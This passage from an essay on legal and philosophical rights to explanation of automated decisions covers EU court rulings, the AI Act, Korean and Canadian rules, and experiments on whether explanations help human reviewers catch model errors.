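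This ruling fits the argument for main factors quite well, because the court judged an explanation by whether people could use it rather than by how much it contained. But it did not hold that a list of main factors is always enough. The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and on a literal reading that means more than the most important items. The court also suggested that, for a credit profile like this one, the Austrian court might accept a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, but it left that decision to the Austrian court. Such an explanation can be useful without mentioning everything the model used.

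The bank could probably satisfy the ruling by giving the refused applicant the loan rule and her three answers. The court objected to material too long or too technical to help. The rule describes the model completely, but it is a single sentence that anyone can understand.

The phrase "actually applied" also rules out the kind of explanation the woman seems to have received, which did not match the profile used to refuse her the contract. She could hardly have proved the mismatch from the explanation alone. The court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A company that claims a fuller explanation would expose trade secrets must instead give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This limits the company's control over what it discloses, but only for people willing to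 pursue a complaint.

### "Main elements" and "main criteria"

Two newer laws on AI use wording closer to "main factors". Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, says they must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements".

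The main elements of a decision can differ from the main factors of a model. If a loan officer overruled a favourable score because of something in the applicant's file, that reason would be a main element of the decision even though the model did not use it. If the officer simply followed the score, the main elements would be hard to explain without saying what had produced the score. The Act does not specify a method for choosing the main elements, so Article 86 leaves at least as much discretion as Regulation B does.

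It is uncertain whether a refused borrower can use this right yet. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has nominally applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 there is no high-risk system for the right to apply to.

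South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters. Article 34 requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening, to have a way of explaining the system's final result, the "main criteria" used to reach it, and, in outline, the training data. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* reports that the authorities will not impose fines until a grace period ends.

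"Criteria" could mean more than "factors". The refused applicant's factors are her income, her debt and her payment record, while the bank's criterion is that she needs a steady income and either low debt or a good payment record. If regulators read "criteria" this way, a Korean bank would have to explain how the factors combine, which an American bank does not have to do. But the Korean duty applies only to the extent that an explanation is technically feasible, so a bank with an opaque model might claim that it cannot give the main criteria. The EU court, by contrast, has ruled out complexity as an excuse.

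## How the effect on people changes the explanation owed

American credit law requires reasons only for unwelcome decisions, and the EU's AI Act requires them only for significant ones. Both rules reflect the common belief that the more a decision affects people, the more explanation they should get. But "affects" can mean three things: how directly a model's output reaches someone, how much harm it can do, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

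### Directness, severity and reversibility

*Directness of impact* is how few decisions come between a model's output and its effect on a person. *Severity* is how much the person stands to lose. *Reversibility* is how fully someone could later restore the person to the position they would otherwise have been in. The table applies all three to five uses of a model.

| Output | Directness | Severity | Reversibility |
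|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | High: it appears on the viewer's screen at once | Very low: a dull evening | High: the viewer picks another film |
| Loan refusal | High if the program decides alone | Moderate, depending on what the loan was for | Partial: the applicant can try again, but may have lost a purchase |
| Benefit cut | High if the program stops the payment | High for someone without savings | Partial: back pay replaces the money but may not reverse an eviction |
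| Parole score | Lower: a board sees the score and then decides | Very high: months or years in prison | None for the time already served |
| Flood model used to set insurance prices | Low: an insurer turns the estimates into prices | Usually moderate, but high if a household can't afford cover | High for the price, low for an uninsured flood |

How directly a model's output affects someone is a better guide to what an explanation should cover than to how full it should be. A film recommendation reaches the viewer directly, while a parole board decides how to use a prisoner's risk score, yet few people would say the viewer is owed the fuller explanation. The prisoner needs to know what raised the score and how the board used it, because a board may ignore a high score or treat it as decisive. A household whose insurance has become more expensive may not care how the flood model predicts a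 river's path, but it needs to know which facts about the house the insurer used, in case one is wrong. The insurer has more reason to ask about the model itself, since a fault there would distort prices across a whole region.

The severity of a decision's effect on someone affects how much effort should go into explaining it, and its reversibility affects when the explanation should arrive. If the effect can't be undone, an early explanation may be more useful than a long one. For example, if a department explains a benefit cut in a letter that arrives after the payment has stopped, the claimant may successfully challenge the cut but still miss a rent payment. Sending the same letter two weeks earlier could prevent that harm.

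The explanation the law requires depends only loosely on how severely a decision affects someone. For example, the EU's highest court required a proper explanation in a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

### When people expect an explanation

Explanations also take up time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. New doctors therefore have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors, who make fewer errors and whose time is worth more, do not. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that society expects a decision-maker to give an explanation under three conditions:

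1. **The decision affects someone else.** Investors who lose their own money need not tell anyone what their strategy was, but a client whose money they lose may be entitled to know.
2. **It is useful to know whether the decision was a mistake.** The knowledge might lead to compensation or to better decisions in future. A casino has no use for a winning roulette player's reasons, because it cannot recover the money and the situation will not repeat itself.
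3. **There is some reason to suspect a mistake.** The inputs might be irrelevant, forbidden or incomplete, as when a lender refuses a loan without checking the applicant's credit report. The result might be strange, as when a self-driving car swerves off an empty road. Or the decision-maker might have both the power and the incentive to benefit at other people's expense, as company directors sometimes do.

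Each condition for demanding an explanation can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. People may demand an explanation with little evidence of a mistake if the injury is serious and a court could put it right, or for a minor harm if the evidence is strong.

American law broadly fits this pattern. A person who sues must show an injury that the court can redress, and must usually allege some wrongdoing before the other side has to explain itself. But there are large exceptions to the rule that graver effects call for more explanation. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, yet nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness, even if the verdict sends someone to prison for life. One justification is that jurors who had to explain themselves in public might choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones. Under strict liability,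 a manufacturer must compensate a person injured by a badly designed product, regardless of why it chose the design.

The reason for protecting juries does not apply to software because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, software feels no social pressure. The example of strict liability is still relevant, since victims would have less need to know how a model had gone wrong if the company had to compensate everyone it harmed.

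Requiring people to have some reason for suspicion before they are owed an explanation is hard to apply to opaque models. If a bank hides its use of place of birth behind a true statement about debt, the refusal looks normal, so the applicant would need an explanation to find the evidence that would entitle them to one. Distrust of the bank's incentives might count as a reason, but it would justify explanations for all the bank's customers, whether or not anything seemed wrong with their own case. American credit law takes this approach and does not require refused applicants to point to any sign of a mistake.

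The usefulness condition is also in tension with the idea that irreversible harm calls for more explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that if there is no recourse for a harm, explaining it does not justify the resources required. Read strictly, this would give the least explanation to people whose losses nobody can repair. In practice it rarely would, because money can partly compensate a prisoner who has served an extra year, and finding the fault may spare the next prisoner the same harm.

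### Explanation as a way to steer one's own life

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to understand how institutions make decisions about them so that they can look after their own interests. Vredenburgh calls this "informed self-advocacy". On this view, people need explanations even when no one has made a mistake. They can plan around the rules before a decision, and object afterwards if someone has applied the rules wrongly or if the rules are unfair.

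Suppose a parole score gives credit for completed training courses. A prisoner who learns this at the start of a sentence can enrol on one, but by the parole hearing it is too late, however accurate the score is.

The two arguments differ most in the case of a bank that everyone knows never makes mistakes. The conditions set out by Doshi-Velez and colleagues would give its customers little claim to an explanation. On Vredenburgh's argument, a refused applicant would still need to know the loan rule to decide whether to look for a salaried job, pay off her debt or give up on the loan.

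The argument also supports giving more explanation when a decision has serious effects and the person can't easily switch to another provider. A parole board or benefits office can change the course of someone's life, and that person usually can't take their case to a competitor, whereas someone who dislikes a service's film recommendations can cancel the subscription.

People's need to plan supports publishing the rules in advance more clearly than it supports explaining every decision in detail. Planning also requires factors that people can change. The three-rule alternative to COMPAS predicts that any man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested again. A man of 19 cannot change his age, so he can only object that age should not count for so much.

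Publishing rules also has a drawback, because people can change the evidence without changing the facts behind it. An applicant who knew how the bank defined "steady income" might move money between accounts to create twelve regular deposits. The bank would then have to choose between a rule that people can plan around and one that is harder to cheat. That choice is easier if the factors are things the bank wants, such as lower debt, since an applicant who pays off debt to meet the rule has become a better risk.

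### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has tried to turn this kind of judgement into a score. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets departments' rules for managing data and technology, introduced a directive on automated decisions in 2019. The directive does not apply to private companies, so it would cover a department that cut someone's benefits but not the bank.

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers only decisions that directly affect people's rights, privileges or interests. A program's output counts even if it is only a score or a summary and an official makes the final decision. For example, the directive would apply to a flood model if an official used its output to decide whether a household could have a grant, but not if a department used the model purely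 for research.

The directive also excludes programs that only apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. This exclusion depends on whether a program replaces human judgement and ignores how much people stand to lose. Someone whose date of birth the department recorded wrongly could lose as much as someone misjudged by a complicated model.

For a system that is covered, the department fills in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The version from May 2026 has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points:

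| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Data | 55 |
| Impact | 52 |
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |

The department's risk score, as a share of the 169 points, determines the system's level. If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for reducing risks, it deducts 15% from its risk score before determining the level.

The next table combines these bands with each level's description and duties to explain, from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

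| Level | Score | Typical effect | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | A published explanation of common results |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | An individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | As for Level II |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | As for Level II |

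In the descriptions, severity and irreversibility increase together. They often do in practice, but some irreversible effects are minor, such as missing a place on a one-off weekend course.

The score measures the risk of the whole project, so it can differ a lot from the effect on a person. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision, and no points for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or about 36%, which is only Level II. To reach Level IV, it would need at least 69 of the remaining 109 points. A system that scored nothing for impact could reach 69%, which is Level III.

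Adding up points for a system's data, design and effect on people lets clean data offset the loss of someone's liberty. There is still a case for counting data and design, because poor data and an untested algorithm are reasons to suspect mistakes, which is one of the conditions Doshi-Velez and colleagues give for requiring an explanation.

The deduction for safeguards can even reduce the explanation a person gets without reducing their loss. Suppose a system for checking benefit claims scores 45 points, or 26.6%, which puts it in Level II. If the department earns 62 points for its consultations, privacy measures and other safeguards, the system's risk score falls to 38.25, or 22.6%, and it moves down to Level I. Under the 2023 text, a claimant whose benefit it stopped would then no longer get an individual explanation unless another law required one.

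The level can also be lower when staff lack information. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells staff who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so when the question is about risk, they score an unknown danger as a small one.

The directive has four levels, based on how gravely a decision affects people, but only two standards of explanation, one for Level I and one for all higher levels. Other safeguards increase more gradually. Level II requires at least one outside expert to review the system, Level III also requires a human to make the final decision, and Level IV requires at least two reviewers and approval from the Treasury Board.

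### How the Canadian duty changed

An early draft did give directness a separate role. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* required less explanation when a system only made recommendations than when it made decisions. At Level III, people would automatically get an explanation of a decision but would have to ask for one of a recommendation. At Levels I and II, they could ask for an explanation of a decision, but the draft required none for a recommendation.

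The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) dropped this distinction. It required a "meaningful explanation" without specifying what that had to contain, and an FAQ page was enough at Level I. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies) listed explanation among the directive's challenges and risks.

The 2023 version filled the gap. A person whom a department refuses must now learn, in plain language:

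- what part the system played in the decision,
- what data it used and where the data came from,
- what criteria it applied to the person's data,
- what it produced and how to interpret that, and
- why the department reached its decision, including the principal factors.

This is much more than a list of main factors, especially if "criteria", as in South Korea's law, includes how the factors combine.

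A further review began in 2024. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring departments to tell people in advance about every automated system, including those at Level I, and to publish a general explanation of each one along with the results of any audits. Someone refused a benefit would receive a link to that explanation and an account of their own case. The account could describe the scoring or the weights of certain factors, and would have to cover how officials had used the system's output.

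That last requirement improves the explanation owed for indirect effects. The 2023 text required a department to describe the system's role, but not what its staff had done with the result. Under the new requirement, a claimant could learn that the system had flagged the claim as high risk and that an official had then rejected it for a different reason.

It is less clear who would receive individual explanations. The layout of the proposed text suggests that they start at Level II, but the slides in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) label them "Level 3, 4". The slides also propose ending the duty to release source code, on the grounds that it no longer applies to other government software. This change might affect outside researchers, though few claimants would miss the code.

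IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, a note from an advertising trade body, reports that the government has since updated the directive and that public explanations are among its key elements. The current assessment tool refers to section numbers that do not match those in the proposal, so the adopted text differs from it. The proposal is therefore better evidence of what the government wanted to change than of the exact duties now in force.

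### Could testing replace explanation?

Alex John London challenges the idea that the explanation owed should grow with the severity of a decision's effects. He argues that even in medicine, where those effects are among the most severe, proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Medical theories about why treatments work have often been incomplete or wrong, so doctors who insist on an explanation may end up preferring a convincing story to a better result. Suppose an opaque system finds 95 of every 100 tumours and an explainable one finds 90. Choosing the explainable system would mean missing five more tumours in every 100, with serious harm to those patients. Rudin would reply that this choice seldom arises, but London's argument is persuasive where it does.

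The argument that accuracy can stand in for an explanation is weaker for loans and benefits than for medical diagnosis. A biopsy can show whether the system was right about a tumour, but a bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid the loan, so it cannot fully test its refusals. The patient and the hospital also both want a correct diagnosis, whereas a bank may profit from a rule that treats some applicants unfairly.

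The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes the broader argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want to understand a model for a further purpose, such as justifying their reliance on it or preventing discrimination. Krishnan argues that other methods, including testing, may serve those purposes.

For discrimination, this is largely right, since an auditor often has to compare refusal rates anyway. Doshi-Velez and colleagues favour explanations but accept the point. They also mention mathematical guarantees, which can be better still when a problem is precise enough. People can trust a lottery because its procedure is fair, although nobody can fully explain the numbers it draws.

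Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that statistics on a system's overall performance cannot settle who was to blame for a particular decision. If tests show that a bank's software reads 99% of statements correctly, a seasonal worker whose statements it misread learns only that such errors are rare. A refused applicant also cannot work out from the accuracy rate what to do next. Krishnan's argument works well for an auditor but much less well for someone who wants to contest a decision or plan around it. Testing is also a poor substitute for explanation when nobody can state in advance what a good outcome would be, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend explanation for such problems.

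In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that the debate has misplaced the duty to explain, which should depend on the kind of decision, whoever or whatever makes it. On this view, a parole decision needs reasons whether a board or a program makes it, while a film recommendation needs none, even if it comes from an opaque network. Canada's directive partly follows this principle, since it requires individual explanations for refusals and covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI.

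People who use an explanation to judge whether a model used acceptable considerations must already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that they could then build those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

This objection seems hasty. A bank may know that income, debt and past payments are proper factors to consider, but not how much debt is too much for a given income. A model can learn that from past loans, and an explanation can still show whether it used any other factors. The objection is stronger when a model's advantage comes from patterns nobody had thought of, because people may not have decided whether using those patterns is acceptable.

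Banking supervisors face this trade-off in practice. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper by Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the added risk. Safeguards could include good control of data, continuous monitoring and human oversight. For models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, supervisors could restrict where the bank uses them or set a minimum for the result.

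Capital models are a good case for this trade. They affect any one customer very indirectly, and no customer has an individual decision to contest. The effect could be severe if a bank failed, but a minimum capital requirement limits the damage even if nobody knows why the model was wrong. A refused loan applicant does have a decision to contest, and she may not know what she would need to change even if monitoring shows that the bank's model works well overall.

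## How automation changes the explanation owed

A bank could use the same loan model in three ways. It could show the output to a loan officer, who reads the application and decides. It could let the output stand unless an officer overrules it within two days. Or it could send out refusals that nobody at the bank has read. The model's factors are the same in all three cases, but the *degree of automation*, meaning how much of the decision happens without a person's judgement, increases from the first to the third.

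Automation is separate from directness of impact, because a fully automated process can still affect someone indirectly. For example, a credit score might go to a second program that sets a spending limit, and then to a third that blocks a payment. The score affects the customer only indirectly, but no person makes a judgment at any step.

Engineers use finer scales of automation, the best known of which has ten levels and was drawn up by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978 for controlling underwater vehicles from a distance. In a widely used later version, a computer at the fifth level acts only if a person approves, while at the sixth it acts unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. If the officer is too busy to review a proposed refusal, the application waits at the fifth level, but the bank refuses it at the sixth.

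### Why automation seems to call for more explanation

A person who makes a decision can give reasons for it and notice when a case is unusual. A loan officer in a fishing town would know that someone with no income in winter may still be a good borrower. If the bank replaces the officer with a program, it loses both abilities, so it seems to owe applicants more explanation than before. An explanation also lets some applicants point out that their case is unusual. A fisherman who learns that the program classed his income as unsteady can reply that he earns a year's pay between April and October.

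European law partly follows this reasoning, since the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision applies to purely automated decisions. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), the medical informatics professor Nigam Shah similarly thinks the law should require a causal explanation when a model automatically denies people loans, bail, housing or job interviews, but that a model advising a doctor may not need one.

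One of Shah's examples is a model that predicted which hospital patients would die. A visit from a priest was one of the strongest signs it used. Doctors who saw this might have stopped trusting the model, even though it was accurate, because a priest's visit does not cause death. But if a patient is likely to die within a day, the useful response is to call the family, and to decide that, a doctor only needs to know that nine of the model's last ten such predictions were correct.

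The example works because calling the family does little harm if the model is wrong. If the hospital used the same prediction to decide who should stop receiving treatment, the doctor would urgently need to know about the priest. So even for a model that only advises, the explanation needed depends on what the doctor will do with the advice.

The argument also assumes that the person really decides. If an officer always follows the model, the only reasons the officer can give the applicant are those behind the model's output, and the officer has to know them to pass them on.

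### A person who checks a model needs reasons too

An officer who sees only the word "refuse" can either trust it or assess the whole application from scratch, which would remove most of the model's benefit. To check the output more quickly, the officer needs to know what it was based on. This suggests a bank that keeps a person involved needs at least as much explanation as one that doesn't, though the explanation is for the officer.

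It is also hard to tell whether a bank officer is checking the model's decisions. Suppose the model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. An officer who approves every decision without reading a single application will be right 98% of the time, but will not have helped any of the 20 people the model misjudged.

Experts can do badly at this even when they are trying. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An expert who could have rated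 a scan correctly may therefore fail to do so after seeing a wrong suggestion. The researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong unusually often, so these figures do not show how often such mistakes happen in hospitals.

Human oversight also failed to prevent discrimination in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants were as likely to follow advice from an AI that discriminated as from one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. If so, better explanations alone might not have changed much, because the overseers weren't looking for the unfairness that applicants would have wanted them to find.

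Having a human in the process is therefore weak evidence that anyone has noticed the odd cases. The next question is whether an explanation helps.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

The early results were discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment sale prices with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum. Some people could see its weights, and others saw only its predictions, which were the same either way. For some people the model used two factors, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight.

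People who could see the two-factor model's weights understood it in the sense that they were best at working out what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people using the eight-factor model with hidden weights, even though the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The second, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's prediction, perhaps because the apartment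 was not unusual enough.

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the harmful effect of the weights disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, tested a possible reason for the harmful effect by warning some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the mistake if they hadn't seen the warning. People who had seen it corrected the price more, and visible weights made no significant difference to them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the extra numbers had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

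This result is interesting because the weights contained the information needed to spot the error. The researchers had used the large weight for bathrooms to invent an apartment that the model would misprice. An analyst given an afternoon could have done the same, but a member of the public working through a dozen apartments did not. The experiments covered only one simple model and one task, with no professional valuers, so they are much better evidence that transparency can fail than that it usually does.

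A medical trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 came closer to real professional work. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six AI predictions came from a standard model and three from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly mattered most to the prediction.

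Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a small harm to an improvement of about 7 points, so the trial does not prove that such explanations are useless. But even with a 7-point improvement, clinicians would have done better without the biased model. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants had not known that models could be systematically biased, and that the researchers thought text might explain a model better than images.

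Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of decisions with a fixed set of options. People given AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by about half a standard deviation, but better than people given only the predictions by just 0.09 standard deviations. This means a typical person with explanations would outperform about 54% of people given only the predictions. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and counterfactual explanations had an effect of −0.02.

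Haag measured how often people were right overall, which is not the same as how often they caught the model's mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that a team's accuracy can rise because people accept correct advice more often, even if they are no better at telling it from incorrect advice. Several earlier studies it cites found that explanations made people accept more advice without making them more selective. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 participants that longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

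Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and suspected that the participants had never had a chance to learn. Most experiments lasted a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right.

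When people received explanations but no such feedback, the team scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two partners. When they received both, it scored 0.30 above, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made little difference. Explanations may therefore be most useful to people who can learn, over many cases, which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. No study in the collection randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the experiments could account for this pattern.

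If Berger and colleagues are right, lending is a bad setting for human review, because officers may wait years for feedback on the loans they approve and get none on the ones they refuse.

### What an overseer can use

Results from single experiments in 2026 vary a lot. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested letting the model handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to people, which many organisations might find attractive. The model was wrong on 76 of the 122 cases passed to people, and people who saw its incorrect answers adopted them more than half the time. Showing the model's answers made people's judgement less independent in the cases where independent judgement was most needed.

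*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reported better results. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, and reviewers checked whether each case met a list of requirements. People with an AI assistant generally did better than either people or the assistant alone. They accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, also describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

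One plausible reason for the difference is how easily people could check what they were told. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites evidence that whether people can independently verify a claim predicts their reliance on AI better than whether they receive an explanation. A reviewer can look for a missing document in a court file, but a clinician can't easily check why a coloured patch on an X-ray should indicate pneumonia. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that, in a study of chest X-rays, explanations people could verify did lead them to check the images.

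This would change what the bank shows its officer. The officer can't check "Income accounts for 56% of this refusal" by looking at the application. If the explanation were "Income not steady: no deposits found in March or April", with a link to the statements, the officer could check it in a few seconds and see whether the model had misread the file. This second explanation contains less information about the model but is more useful for catching its mistakes.

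The bank could also ask officers to record a view before they see the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that explain the AI from methods that make people consider the evidence for themselves, and this is one of the second kind. Participants in the third apartment experiment did roughly the same thing. It takes longer, so a bank that bought a model to save time may not want to do it for every application.

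Explanations can also show people when to leave a task to the AI. In two experiments, *Knowing (Not) to Know* found that experts who received an explanation of an AI's general logic at the start became better judges of their own ability, and so delegated more often and more effectively. That is a reason to teach officers how the model works before they begin, even if they don't see its weights beside every application.

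None of this evidence supports relying on a veto alone. People may not use an approval button or a veto well, and explaining the output doesn't reliably fix that. A bank could learn more about how its own officers perform by adding a few applications with known mistakes to their work than by looking at their approval rate.

### When a score is already the decision

Courts have to decide how much of a decision was really automated, since legal rights can depend on it. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked about the score, the agency told her what it was and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which information it had used or how much each item counted,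 saying these were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

If that had been right, nobody would have owed her an explanation of the score. The lender had made a decision but generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, claimed not to have made a decision.

The GDPR's rule has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The CJEU held that "decision" includes calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and its effects were significant because, as the German court had found, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The score therefore counted as an automated decision in itself where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

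Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person also has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, and the same court explained what that means in its 2025 ruling on the phone contract. The court's earlier scoring case was its first chance to interpret the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

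The ruling fits the experiments well because it depends on what people do with an output. A company cannot avoid the rule just by having someone at another company sign the refusal. The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply, though it is enough if a low score leads to refusal in "almost all cases". If lenders refused 70 of every 100 people with low scores and approved the rest after a proper review, it would be much less clear whether the rule applied.

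It is also uncertain how far the reasoning extends to a bank that uses its own model and has an officer who approves everything. The score would be just as automated and decisive, but the court relied partly on the gap in protection that arises when one company calculates a score and another uses it. A bank with its own model has no such gap, since it can obtain the information itself. If the bank's lawyer stressed that difference, the applicant's lawyer would ask for evidence of how often the officer had disagreed with the score.

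### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

If an officer had refused the application without using a model, the applicant would probably have received a sentence or two about her finances, and nobody would have asked to examine the officer's brain. Some philosophers think it is inconsistent to demand much more explanation from software.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold algorithms to too high a standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People justify their actions by citing beliefs and aims, as in "I refused because I thought she couldn't repay". The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the *intentional stance*. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithmic decisions should be explained in a similar way, and that accounts of a system's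 internal structure are usually the wrong thing to ask for. Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2017) also concluded that AI should, for now, meet a similar standard to people. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* makes the same argument for medicine, where doctors need clear reasons that fit accepted medical thinking but don't need to follow each step of a calculation.

Psychological evidence supports the argument. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment could not report what had influenced their choices, and there is no reason to think loan officers are better at it.

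In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard under which algorithms should be more transparent than people in certain kinds of situation, such as automated transport. Suppose a self-driving car hits a white lorry on a bright day. "It didn't see the lorry" is like the explanation a human driver might give, and it might be enough to settle who was at fault. But if 100,000 other cars run the same software, they may all fail to see the same kind of lorry. Engineers can't repair them without knowing which part of the system failed and why, and Zerilli and colleagues consider that kind of explanation unnecessary in most cases.

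Two further differences support asking more of machines than of people. First, people's mistakes vary more. If one officer distrusts seasonal workers, those workers can try another branch, but a model that underrates them does so at every branch at once. Second, a model is easier to test. The bank can rerun it with one fact changed, whereas an officer would remember the first application. It seems reasonable to expect a test when it is easy to run.

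These arguments bear on different things, and I think they can be reconciled, at least for loans.

The applicant needs the same sort of answer from a model as from an officer, in terms of income, debt and missed payments. But the bank should check more strictly that the model's answer is true. This matters most for language models, whose explanations sound like a person's but often leave out what changed the answer, as in the hint experiments. People also misreport their reasons, but that doesn't justify skipping a test that can be run on the model and not on a person.

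### Software that acts alone

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task by choosing one action after another, such as searching records, sending messages or making payments. Explaining what it did is harder than explaining a single output, even if the explanation leaves out how the underlying model works.

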